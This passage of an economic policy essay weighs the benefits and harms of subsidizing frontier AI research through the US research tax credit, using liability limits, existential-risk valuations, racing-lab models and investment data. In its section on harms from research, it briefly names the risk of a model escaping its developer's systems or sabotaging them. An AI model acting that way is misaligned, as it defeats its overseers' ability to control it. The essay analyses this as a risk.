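Courts can make a company pay for damage, but only up to what the company owns. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion runs an experiment with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the lab's own expected loss is only $500 million, because the accident would bankrupt it and its shareholders would owe nothing more. A precaution that costs $1 billion and halves the chance of the accident would reduce the expected damage by $2.5 billion but the lab's expected loss by only $250 million, so a lab that cares only about profit won't take it.

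The larger the disaster, the smaller the share of the harm that the lab takes into account. If a catastrophe killed most people, no court would be left to award damages. The lab's staff would probably die too, which gives them a strong personal reason to be careful, but their lives are a tiny part of the loss. US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, the lives of 5,000 employees are worth $50 billion, while those of all 340 million Americans are worth about $3.4 quadrillion, nearly 70,000 times as much. Managers may also care about the public, but a lab that slows down to protect the public can lose its market to a rival that doesn't.

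### Which harms come from research

A research subsidy pays for developing AI, not for using it, so the harms that bear on it most directly are those that arise during research. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list many costs that AI companies may impose on others, from higher electricity bills to human extinction. Four of the main ones arise at different stages:

| Harm | During research | During deployment |
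|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A lab trains or tests a model whose behavior nobody understands yet | Businesses and governments give the model access to important systems |
| Misuse | Thieves or imitators obtain a dangerous capability | Users carry out cyberattacks or design weapons |
| Job loss | Very little | Employers replace workers with AI |
| Local power and water costs | Experiments and training runs use data centers | Serving customers uses data centers |

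Loss of control is the harm most closely tied to research, because a model could escape its developer's systems or sabotage them before the developer sells it to anyone. Deciding not to release the model would then be too late to prevent the harm.

Misuse usually requires someone to release a model or leave it poorly protected. Faivre and Cen note that when a release makes cyberattacks easier, the victims pay for the damage and everyone else pays for better defenses. A careful lab can limit misuse of its own models by restricting access. But its research may still help the developers of open-weight models, and so contribute to misuse that the lab would have prevented. Those models are only months behind, and nobody can recall them after their release.

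Power and water costs come from both stages. Epoch AI estimates that about 60 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2025 went to research. In Ohio, the utility AEP warned residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centers. Some of such an increase is extra income for power producers rather than a loss to society. The loss is clearer when a utility builds capacity for data centers that then use less than expected, and other customers cover the cost. Ohio now makes large data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. A rule like this addresses the problem more precisely than changing the research credit would, because it applies to whoever reserves the power, regardless of what they use it for.

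Harms from deployment still matter to the overall balance, since anyone who counts users' enjoyment of better chatbots in *b* should also count the damage that users do. But governments can often deal with those harms when a model is released or used, without giving up the research. Faivre and Cen similarly favor charging close to the customer when harm grows with use, and close to the developer when the harm is hard to reverse.

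### Job loss and the tax bias toward automation

Faivre and Cen argue that replacing workers with software can impose costs on third parties. The replacement is not in itself a negative externality, since the worker's loss may be smaller than what the employer and its customers gain. But if AI makes the same skills less valuable in many occupations at once, displaced workers can't easily move to another job, and governments then spend more on benefits while collecting less payroll tax. Faivre and Cen also cite the economists Falk and Tsoukalas, who propose a tax on automation because laid-off workers buy less from other businesses.

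The tax code may also encourage employers to automate when it isn't worthwhile. The MIT Stone Center puts the effective tax at 25.5 percent on labor and 5 percent on software and equipment. Suppose a worker would do a task for $75 after tax, and software to do it costs $90 to supply. If each rate applies to the full price the employer pays, the worker costs $100.70 and the software costs $94.70. The employer saves $6 by buying the software, even though it uses $15 more of society's resources.

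Critics reply that taxes on automation are hard to define, administer and justify. The same program may replace one employee and make another more productive, and tax officials can't readily tell the two effects apart. There is a little evidence in favor of such taxes. One study of South Korea's change to a tax credit for investment in automation, often called the first robot tax, suggested that such a policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

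Even if the tax code favors automation, that is a weak argument against the research credit. The bias comes mainly from how the code taxes workers and the equipment that replaces them, so employers would still face it if AI labs lost the credit. Cheaper or better AI would increase automation, but so would research in robotics or ordinary software, which gets the same credit.

### How much safety is worth at $10 million a life

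The economist Charles Jones (not the Jones of Jones and Summers) has made the most careful attempts to put a dollar value on the largest harm, existential risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the $10 million value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year.

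Jones then asks how much the country should spend on making AI safer. In the main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction about ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and an entire year's national income would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for the decade. The calculation counts only people alive today.

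Since nobody knows the true figures, Jones repeated the calculation 10 million times with random values, such as a risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. Spending at least 1 percent of national income a year was justified in 65 percent of the runs, and the best amount averaged 8.1 percent across all runs. In 33 percent of the runs the best amount was zero, because the risk was very low, money did little to reduce it, or both. In the main example, the first dollar of safety spending buys roughly $3 of benefit. If the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the same dollar buys about 30 cents of benefit.

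These results show that a risk many people would call small can be extremely expensive. They don't give a value for *h*, because Jones assumes that AI will be developed anyway and asks what reducing the danger is worth, not how much danger another dollar of capability research adds. Jones also describes the labs' actions as having "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

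An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), analyzes whether AI development should continue at all. In its example, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. A year of life is valued at about $250,000, or six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing it therefore costs about 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so society should go ahead. At a 2 percent chance, the cost rises to 12 percent and society should stop immediately.

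In Jones's model, even at a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, society should eventually stop, because people value their lives more as they get richer. When to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. If it loses value slowly, society should continue for 40 years, accepting a 1-in-3 chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If it loses value somewhat faster, society should stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4 percent chance of extinction. Jones calls the yearly risks "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the tradeoff works.

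Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found the same sensitivity in a different model. If AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, society should accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45 percent under one common assumption about risk aversion, but only up to 0.28 percent under another. They prefer the more cautious assumption because it fits most studies of how individuals behave. But nobody has observed people choosing between growth and the survival of humanity, so better data on AI wouldn't be enough to settle how much risk to accept.

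### Slower adoption while the danger is unknown

Delay can be valuable even when a technology will probably turn out well. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2023) models a society that gradually learns whether a new technology is dangerous. If a disaster happens, some industries that use the technology can't go back to the old one (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows.

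For example, suppose an industry would gain $10 billion a year from AI, forever, and the discount rate is 10 percent. If they start now, those gains are worth $110 billion. But AI has a 20 percent chance of proving dangerous in this industry, and adopting it now would then cause a loss of $200 billion. The expected value of adopting now is therefore 0.8 × $110 billion − 0.2 × $200 billion, or $48 billion. If waiting a year would reveal the danger in time, the industry could adopt AI only if it is safe. The gains would start a year later and be worth $100 billion, so the expected value of waiting is 0.8 × $100 billion, or $80 billion, which is $32 billion more than adopting now.

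The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) concludes that faster technical progress calls for slower adoption if the damage from a technology is large and grows with its productivity. Companies adopt the technology too quickly when they don't bear all the damage. A rule that treats every industry alike helps but generally isn't enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports a tentative recommendation to combine a tax on machine learning with restrictions on particular uses.

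Waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. The economist Joshua Gans argues in the Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* (2024) that the possibility of irreversible harm is a reason for more small-scale experiments, which can reveal problems while the damage is still limited. This is a good argument against a complete halt, but it fits well with gradual adoption.

The argument is about using AI, so it bears only indirectly on whether to subsidize research. If hospitals and banks ought to adopt AI slowly, getting a better model a year sooner is worth less to society than to the lab that sells it. That lowers *b* but doesn't make the research itself harmful.

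### Gan's model of three racing labs

Competition can make labs take risks they would all prefer to avoid. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs going through a dangerous period. The period starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing to spend on capability research. Going faster leaves less time for safety research to produce useful knowledge, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys all three. In the model, the labs finish the period in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximizes their combined payoff.

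Gan (a different economist from Gans) distinguishes two reasons labs hurry. The first is that a lab that moves earlier is more likely to dominate the market, which is the business stealing seen in patent races. The second is that the labs share the hazard, but each counts only the damage to itself.

A lab that finishes a month sooner increases its expected payoff by 0.25 percent because it gets the money earlier, and by 2.5 percent because it is more likely to win the prize. Finishing sooner also puts all three labs in more danger, but the lab counts only a third of the resulting loss. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 points. (Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small.) Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough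 to justify the delay, because someone wins the prize however fast the labs go and the danger to all of them is counted.

| | Reduction in danger needed to justify a month's delay | Share of computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3 points | 50% | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 2.75 points | 3.1% | 33% |
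| Racing, but speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is over 90 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. But if the labs already counted all the danger they add, the chance would be 33 percent, and removing the contest would account for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest and the labs' failure to count all the danger multiply each other's effects, so the share attributed to each depends on which Gan removes first. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent.

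The risk inputs are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing on research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from a starting 25 percent to about 4 percent, and the contest accounts for 44 percent of the improvement on average. If the starting chance is below about 12 percent, no contest, however strong, can make the labs race as fast as Gan assumes.

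The mechanism is more convincing than the numbers. Each lab does gain from being early and shares the danger with others. The best pace for the public could be slower still than under the common rule, which reflects only the labs' own interests, or it could be faster, because the model omits what customers gain from better AI.

There is no subsidy in the model either. Its labs divide up a given amount of computing, while a research credit would mostly help them buy more. If a single lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the industry gets only 27 percent of the risk reduction the rule would bring, because the lab's rivals keep racing. This result is still relevant to tax policy because a change in the federal credit would affect every American lab at once, though it wouldn't restrain Chinese ones.

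### The break-even risk

Putting a dollar value on American lives lets us calculate how much extra risk would cancel the benefits of research. Suppose an extra $10 billion of frontier AI research raises the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the United States by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. At $10 million per life, avoiding that risk is worth $100 to each American. For 340 million people, the expected harm is $34 billion, so *h* is $3.40 per research dollar.

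This is slightly more than the top of the 0.4 to 3.3 range for *b* in research generally. If the increase in risk is ten times smaller, *h* is 34 cents, just below the bottom of the range. If it is ten times larger, *h* is $34, far above any published estimate of spillovers. For the harm to cancel a *b* of 0.4, the extra $10 billion would have to raise the risk by about 1 in 850,000; for a *b* of 3.3, by about 1 in 103,000.

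Nobody can measure differences that small, but they can be related to more familiar estimates of the total risk. Suppose the world spends $1 trillion on frontier AI research before the danger has passed. If the total risk is 1 percent and every dollar contributes equally, each $10 billion adds 0.01 percentage points and *h* is $34. But the next dollar may add much less than the average, because other labs would probably create most of the same danger without it. The table gives *h* per research dollar for different combinations:

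| Total risk of catastrophe | The next dollar adds as much as the average | A tenth as much | A hundredth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $170 | $17 | $1.70 |
| 1% | $34 | $3.40 | $0.34 |
| 0.38% | $13 | $1.30 | $0.13 |
| 0.01% | $0.34 | $0.03 | less than $0.01 |

Each of these total risks has some support. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Jones uses 1 percent. Growiec and Prettner cite 0.38 percent from a group of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, and less than 0.01 percent from the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

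Critics can oppose the subsidy without believing that a catastrophe is likely. With a total risk of 0.38 percent, *h* can exceed the lower estimates of *b* even if the next dollar adds only a tenth of the average danger. However, someone who accepts a 1 percent risk can support the subsidy if *b* is high and the next dollar adds very little danger. The table leaves out people in other countries and future generations, and including them would raise *h*, possibly by a lot.

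The same method applies to benefits. A 1-in-100,000 chance of losing 340 million lives amounts to 3,400 expected deaths. If the extra $10 billion of research also led to medical advances that saved 3,400 American lives, the two effects would cancel out. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones makes a similar exception to his cautious results. Longer lives don't lose value as people get richer in the way that extra consumption does, so AI that greatly reduced deaths from disease could justify a considerable risk.

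### Could faster progress be safer?

The calculation assumes that more research means more total danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, dispute this for technology in general. They argue that halting progress isn't safe if dangerous technologies already exist, and that progress can reduce the danger by producing technical solutions and by making societies richer and therefore willing to pay more for safety. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

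Suppose existing weapons carry a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year until someone invents a reliable defense. If that takes 50 years, the total risk is about 4.9 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the defense takes 25 years and the total risk is about 2.5 percent.

This argument is strong for dangers that continue as long as people live with a technology, but weaker for dangers that come from developing the next one. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), doing the same risky experiments earlier leaves the total risk unchanged, but faster growth increases it if the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace. For example, if doubling the pace makes each year four times as dangerous, the total risk doubles even though the danger lasts half as long.

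If research only brings a danger forward, the cost is much smaller than in the break-even calculation. Moving a 1 percent chance of death forward by a month costs each American about $200 in expected life, while adding a new 1 percent risk costs $100,000. The main disagreement is therefore whether frontier research adds danger or only changes when it arrives. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft by Aschenbrenner, raised both possibilities. If inventing is like drawing balls from an urn, one of which is deadly, drawing faster doesn't change the odds of drawing the deadly one. But if more people and computing speed up the building of unsafe AI more than safe AI, slower growth is better.

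The economists' argument also relies on governments responding sensibly to danger. In an earlier version of it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly enough or acceleration itself adds enough danger. People who worry about an AI race think both may be happening. According to a *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad had another objection to the 2020 draft. It treated consumption as the source of danger, but he argued that the worst risks more plausibly come from new technology, so making people richer may not be enough to reduce them.

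The 2024 version is about accelerating all technology at once, so it supports a general research subsidy better than it supports including AI in one. If vaccines and cybersecurity advanced faster while AI did not, society might get many of the same protections with less new danger.

### Using AI to make AI safe

Supporters can answer that making AI safe may require advanced AI. Labs plan to use each generation of AI to help align the next, meaning to make its goals compatible with what people want. On this view, some capability research also contributes to safety, and a lab that fell far behind would have worse tools for safety work.

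That is plausible, but better safety tools don't automatically make development safer. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept the same pace. But they race faster because the danger is lower, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. The same AI researchers can also work on capabilities, which shortens the time available for safety. How much a subsidy helps depends on how labs divide the extra research between safety and capabilities, and the present credit doesn't influence that choice.

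### How far to trust the risk estimates

Estimates of AI risk are judgments about something unprecedented, and experts disagree by a factor of thousands. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions these estimates because people are bad at thinking about very small probabilities and a survey's wording can influence the answers. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI research society, who thinks the leading survey asks too many questions from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction.

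Jones compares AI to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans facing a 0.3 percent risk of death gave up about 4 percent of national income. Lashkari points out that Covid was clearly killing people, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what to spend money on. Many proposals to reduce the danger would also slow AI development, so society would lose some of AI's benefits in addition to the money spent.

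These doubts are reasonable, but they don't show that *h* is low. Even if the survey's flaws made its median of 5 percent ten times too high, a 0.5 percent risk would still matter. A government that dislikes uncertainty might plan for the worst plausible estimate, an approach that Lashkari also raises. The doubts make it unwise, however, to base a tax rate on any single number.

### Liability and direct rules

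Many economists would prefer to handle these harms through liability or regulation. Liability works best for harms that are large enough to sue over but small enough for the lab to pay. Governments could extend it to larger harms by requiring labs to carry insurance, but no insurer could pay for a catastrophe either.

Liability can also discourage useful work. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. Whether that was a loss depends on how many of the implants that were not developed would have been safe.

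Direct rules can prevent harm, and they suit catastrophes better because they don't depend on collecting damages afterward. The United States has few rules that limit frontier research. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, it could reduce the danger by increasing safety work but wouldn't stop the race. If every lab raised the share of its computing used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the model's chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent.

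Setting a tax equal to the harm would require a reliable estimate of it, and Faivre and Cen consider the harm from frontier AI especially hard to quantify. They see taxes as a complement to other rules, partly because the revenue could pay for oversight. Withdrawing the research credit requires less information, since the government only has to judge that *h* is at least as large as *b*. But it is a weak remedy. If an extra dollar of research does $3.40 of harm to outsiders, removing a credit worth about 8 cents leaves nearly all of that harm unpriced.

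## The case against: private money is already plentiful

Regardless of how dangerous AI is, critics also argue that if investors would pay for frontier research anyway, a subsidy buys no extra research and just moves money from taxpayers to shareholders. Matt Gardner of ITEP told Faler that the idea of companies building AI infrastructure because of tax law "doesn't pass the laugh test". The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, the white paper behind Wyden's August plan, calls existing incentives for data centers "unnecessary and wasteful".

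Gardner and the Senate staff were mainly discussing write-offs for equipment, which mostly postpone tax. Their reasoning applies more strongly to the research credit, because it permanently reduces a company's tax.

### How much money there is

Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs expect $581 billion of AI investment in the United States in 2026 and about $1 trillion worldwide, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). The Senate staff wrote that "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest networks of data centers, would spend roughly $700 billion on data centers this year. They gave no source, but the number is close to what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft themselves expected to spend. If it came from there, the two estimates count different things:

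| Estimate for 2026 | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, United States | $581 billion | AI investment in the country by all companies |
| Goldman Sachs, world | About $1 trillion | AI investment by all companies |
| Analysts' consensus | $794 billion | All capital spending by US hyperscalers, in any country |
| Four companies' forecasts, October | $720–740 billion | All their capital spending, in any country |

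Goldman's economists started from the consensus figure and subtracted what the hyperscalers spent in 2022, assuming that nearly all the growth since then went to AI. They also excluded spending on projects abroad and added spending by other companies. Their figure is a better estimate of AI investment in the United States than the consensus figure, but its assumptions are hard to check.

Spending is still growing quickly. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) puts their 2025 total at $359 billion, which they expect to double in one year. In November, Goldman forecast that AI spending would reach an annual rate of $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business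 investment in 2027* (2026).

Much of this money pays for serving customers, not for research. AI developers' filings give a closer measure of research spending. Anthropic reported $8.9 billion of computing and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If research took 60 percent of that, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, Anthropic spent about $5.4 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in six months. Its revenue was $16.3 billion and its operating loss was $0.7 billion, so revenue covered about 96 percent of its operating costs. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, put $7.7 billion of capital spending into AI in the first quarter, even though its AI business lost $2.5 billion in those three months, according to Morningstar's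 *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

Investors have been just as generous. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that the company has raised $141 billion in total and still has $131 billion of it.

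The established companies need help even less. ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026) covers Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and the bank JPMorgan Chase. These six also hold nearly half a trillion dollars in cash (Groz, *The Companies That Got $83 Billion in Tax Breaks Last Year*, 2026). The research credit is a fairly small part of the $83 billion. Alphabet's credit was $2.1 billion of its $18.4 billion in tax breaks.

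### Why a rich company can still do too little research

Suppose a lab could run a $1 billion project that would earn it $950 million and bring other people $2 billion. The lab will turn the project down even if it has $131 billion in the bank, because the project loses money. A 7 percent subsidy would cut the lab's cost to $930 million, so the lab would go ahead. Plentiful capital is therefore a reason to reject the argument that subsidies are needed because companies can't find money for good projects, but not the argument that they are needed because companies ignore benefits to others.

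A subsidy's effect depends on how a lab responds when the next dollar of research becomes cheaper. A 7 percent subsidy changes the decision only on projects that the lab expects to return between 93 cents and $1 per dollar spent, because it would fund more profitable projects anyway and would still reject less profitable ones. A lab that expects enormous returns from its main projects may have few others in that range. But labs also decide how many chips to give each experiment, and the last few chips may add little to the result, so some spending is always close to breaking even.

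### What $7 billion buys

Suppose frontier labs do $100 billion of research a year and the effective subsidy is 7 percent, a little below the research credit's average rate. The government pays them $7 billion. If each 1 percent fall in cost raises research by 1 percent, the subsidy produces $7 billion of extra research. If research rises by only 0.2 percent instead, the subsidy produces $1.4 billion, and the government pays $5 for each extra dollar of research.

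Whether either result is worthwhile depends on *b* − *h*, the benefit of the extra research to outsiders minus the harm. The table keeps the earlier assumption that each dollar of tax costs the rest of the economy 25 cents. It also subtracts the small private losses on the added projects and includes the subsidy on the extra research itself.

| Value of *b* − *h* per dollar | Country's gain if research rises by $7 billion | Country's gain if research rises by $1.4 billion |
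|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $21.0 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 1 | $4.9 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| 0.4 | $0.7 billion | −$1.3 billion |
| 0 | −$2.1 billion | −$1.8 billion |
| −3 | −$23.1 billion | −$6.0 billion |

The subsidy pays off if outsiders gain at least 30 cents net per extra dollar of research with the strong response, or $1.30 with the weak one. The general estimates of *b* run from 0.4 to 3.3. If harms were negligible, that whole range would meet the lower threshold, but only estimates of at least 1.3 would meet the higher one.

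These calculations value a dollar for shareholders the same as a dollar for anyone else. Many people would disagree, particularly when the shareholders are rich or live abroad. If the companies' gains count for nothing, the thresholds rise to about $1.34 and $6.34. The second is well above any general estimate of *b*, so the value placed on shareholders' gains can by itself determine whether the subsidy is justified.

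### Which response is likelier at the frontier

Tax incentives raise research spending in general. *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States* (Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, describes the evidence for this as strong. But a 2020 OECD comparison of about 20 countries found that large firms tend to respond less than small ones. Small firms are more likely to be short of cash, so a tax credit can determine whether they do a project at all. Most of the large firms in such studies are themselves far smaller than Alphabet or Meta.

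Nobody seems to have measured how frontier labs respond to R&D tax subsidies, and the available evidence is weak. In 2022, the US began spreading research deductions over five years, which raised the after-tax cost of research for a profitable company by about 5 percent. Spending on AI still rose sharply, but so did interest in AI, which might have hidden a real response to the tax change. Companies also seem to invest heavily whether or not their credits are growing. Meta's credit rose more than fivefold between 2023 and 2025 while Alphabet's grew by about a third, but Alphabet plans more capital spending for 2026, at $195–205 billion compared with Meta's $135–145 billion.

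Interest rates, like tax credits, change what a project costs. Goldman's economists found that hyperscalers were willing to borrow and seemed unaffected by high rates, according to 财联社's *事关AI支出激增影响，高盛：多头和空头都判断错了* (2026), a Chinese news report on their research. If high rates don't deter these companies, a small reduction in research costs probably won't encourage them much. The economists also found that hyperscalers had paid for much of their AI investment by buying back fewer of their own shares. If a tax credit doesn't change such a company's research plans, it leaves more money for buybacks, which is the transfer to shareholders that critics describe.

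### Subsidies that end up with suppliers

Labs can respond to lower costs only if someone can supply more chips, power and skilled staff. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering computing capacity. Anthropic rents capacity in Memphis from SpaceX, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month, which it would be unlikely to do if computing capacity were easy to find. In August, every indicator in a set Goldman Sachs tracks, including rental prices for AI chips, was near the top of its range since 2022.

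When research inputs are scarce, a subsidy can produce little extra research even if labs respond strongly to lower costs. Suppose labs want 1 percent more research for each 1 percent fall in its cost, but suppliers provide only 0.25 percent more for each 1 percent rise in their prices. A 7 percent subsidy then raises suppliers' prices by 5.6 percent. The labs' own cost falls by only 1.4 percent, so they do 1.4 percent more research, and four-fifths of the subsidy goes to suppliers. The labs' recorded spending still rises by about 7 percent, mostly because of the higher prices, so measuring only spending would make the subsidy look very effective.

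The economist Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that when the federal government spends more on research, part of the money goes into higher pay for scientists and engineers, since training new ones takes years. He studied direct spending, not tax credits, but a credit also increases demand for researchers. Other employers then have to match the higher pay, so a subsidy for one field can reduce research in another. At AI labs, chips now matter more than salaries, and a subsidy could similarly raise prices for universities and small companies that rent the same chips.

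This argument has limits. Labs can do more research without more chips by using some that now serve paying customers, though they lose sales. Supply also grows over time, as high prices encourage companies to build chip factories and power plants. Not every input is scarce. Goldman's economists found few signs nationally that data centers were crowding out other construction, partly because work on subsidized factories was slowing. The weak response of 0.2 is therefore probably closer to the truth for the next year or two, but the response over a decade could be considerably stronger.

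### Should the rate fall as companies do more research?

A government could keep the subsidy but lower the rate as a company's R&D spending rises. In *Optimal Taxation and R&D Policies*, Akcigit, Hanley and Stantcheva (2022) found that such a subsidy, combined with a flat corporate tax, would work almost as well as the best policy they could design. This result has little to do with whether large AI companies would do the research anyway, though it might appeal to people who oppose credits for them.

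In their model, some firms are much better at research than others, and the government can't tell which, but it can offer a choice of terms that appeal to different firms. Suppose firms can choose either a 20 percent research subsidy with a 30 percent profit tax, or a 5 percent subsidy with a 20 percent tax. Two firms each spend $100 on research, and the better one makes a profit of $200 while the other makes $50. The better firm pays a net $40 under the first option and $35 under the second, so it takes the smaller subsidy. The other firm receives a net $5 under the first option and pays $5 under the second, so it takes the larger subsidy. Better firms care more about keeping their profits, so a government can encourage their research without giving them large subsidies.

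Akcigit and colleagues estimated the model using American firms' accounts and patents, and took the size of spillovers from Bloom and colleagues' work. Their result depends on their finding that better firms get disproportionately more innovation out of each research dollar. The model allows for spillovers and monopoly power but not for catastrophic harm. It also assumes that the government can't see firms' research ability, which may be less true of frontier AI, where anyone can test the handful of leading models. The model is therefore a reason to question a flat rate, but it doesn't help much in deciding what the rate for frontier labs should be.

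Someone worried mainly about waste would want nearly the opposite schedule, with no credit for research a company would do anyway and a high rate for the rest. On $100 of research, a 10 percent credit on everything costs the same $10 as a 20 percent credit on spending above a fixed $50, but the second pays twice as much for the next dollar. However, no one knows what a company would have done anyway. If a lab triples its research every year with or without help, last year's spending is only a third of this year's, so a credit for the increase would still pay mostly for research the lab would have done without it.

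### Waste or danger

The more of the subsidy that goes to research companies would have done anyway, the less it can add to the danger from AI, so critics who call it both wasteful and dangerous are describing effects that limit each other. If the subsidy leads to no extra frontier research, the country loses about $1.75 billion on the $7 billion in the example, however dangerous AI is.

Critics can hold both views, but then they need to say which problem is bigger. With the weak response, the waste is $1.8 billion, and the net harm exceeds it only if each extra dollar of research does more than $1.30 of net harm. Someone who puts the total risk of catastrophe at 1 percent, and thinks the next dollar adds as much risk as the average dollar, would estimate the harm at $34 per dollar. The extra $1.4 billion of research would then do more than $40 billion of net harm, even if *b* were 3.3, and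 the waste would hardly matter. If the next dollar adds only a hundredth as much risk, the harm is 34 cents, which is less than even the lowest general estimate of *b*, and waste is the only serious objection.

Ending the subsidy would fix the problem if the problem is waste, and people worried about safety would then need other policies. If the problem is danger, ending the subsidy would help only a little. If research doubles every year, as the four companies' capital spending is doing, a 7 percent cut in research would delay it by about five weeks, and a 1.4 percent cut by about one week.

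The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff clearly chose to argue that the subsidies are wasteful. They wrote that their proposals would not end data center construction or endanger American leadership in AI, and they wanted the revenue to help workers and communities. Their position is consistent, but it means they cannot also claim that the tax change would slow AI down.

Supporters of the tax break face the same choice. If they warn that losing it would cause AI companies to invest much less, they have to defend the extra research against the charge that it is harmful. Saying that the companies will keep investing regardless answers the safety worry, but leaves supporters with a weak case for spending public money.

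### Smaller companies and a possible slump

Private money is plentiful for only a few companies. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the driverless-car company Waymo raised about 65 percent of the world's venture capital, according to *Global AI Investment Hits $1 Trillion in 2026* (Blake, 2026). A newcomer with an unusual idea may be unable to do the research without support, and research on new ideas is the most likely to benefit others.

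The present tax rules serve such companies badly. Pecoraro and colleagues used confidential tax returns for 2012–2016, when the corporate tax rate was 35 percent, to calculate what firms gained from the research credit and deduction together. The average firm earned 41 cents of tax benefits per dollar of research spending, but delays in receiving those benefits reduced their value to 36 cents. For young and small firms with losses, the value was only 23 cents. Firms also have to use up their oldest losses and credits before newer ones, so a company with many years of losses may wait a long time before a new credit saves it any tax.

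Congress could pay unused credits in cash. Pecoraro and colleagues found that this would improve incentives most for young and small firms, but that larger firms with losses hold most of the unused credits, so much of the money would go to them. In AI, that could mean a very large payment to a lab like OpenAI. The reply about small companies is therefore a good argument for some kind of research support, but not for the general credit in its current form. Few of these companies are developing frontier models anyway, given the cost.

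Investment could also fall. Reuters reports concerns that higher borrowing costs and more skeptical investors will hold back AI spending, especially now that companies rely more on debt. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, three firms that rent out AI computing, fell by more than 30 percent in October as investors compared spending on infrastructure with revenue. Anthropic's $131 billion is much less than its commitments to buy computing, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. To meet them, it will need either much more revenue or investors who keep funding it for years.

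If that enthusiasm faded, labs would have to choose between projects much more carefully, and a subsidy might then lead to more extra research than it does today. But the credit is poorly suited to a slump, because it shrinks when a company cuts its research, and a company that starts losing money has to wait for the credit when it most needs cash. Goldman still expects AI to drive most of the growth in US business investment in 2027.

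## Proposals to exclude frontier AI or attach conditions

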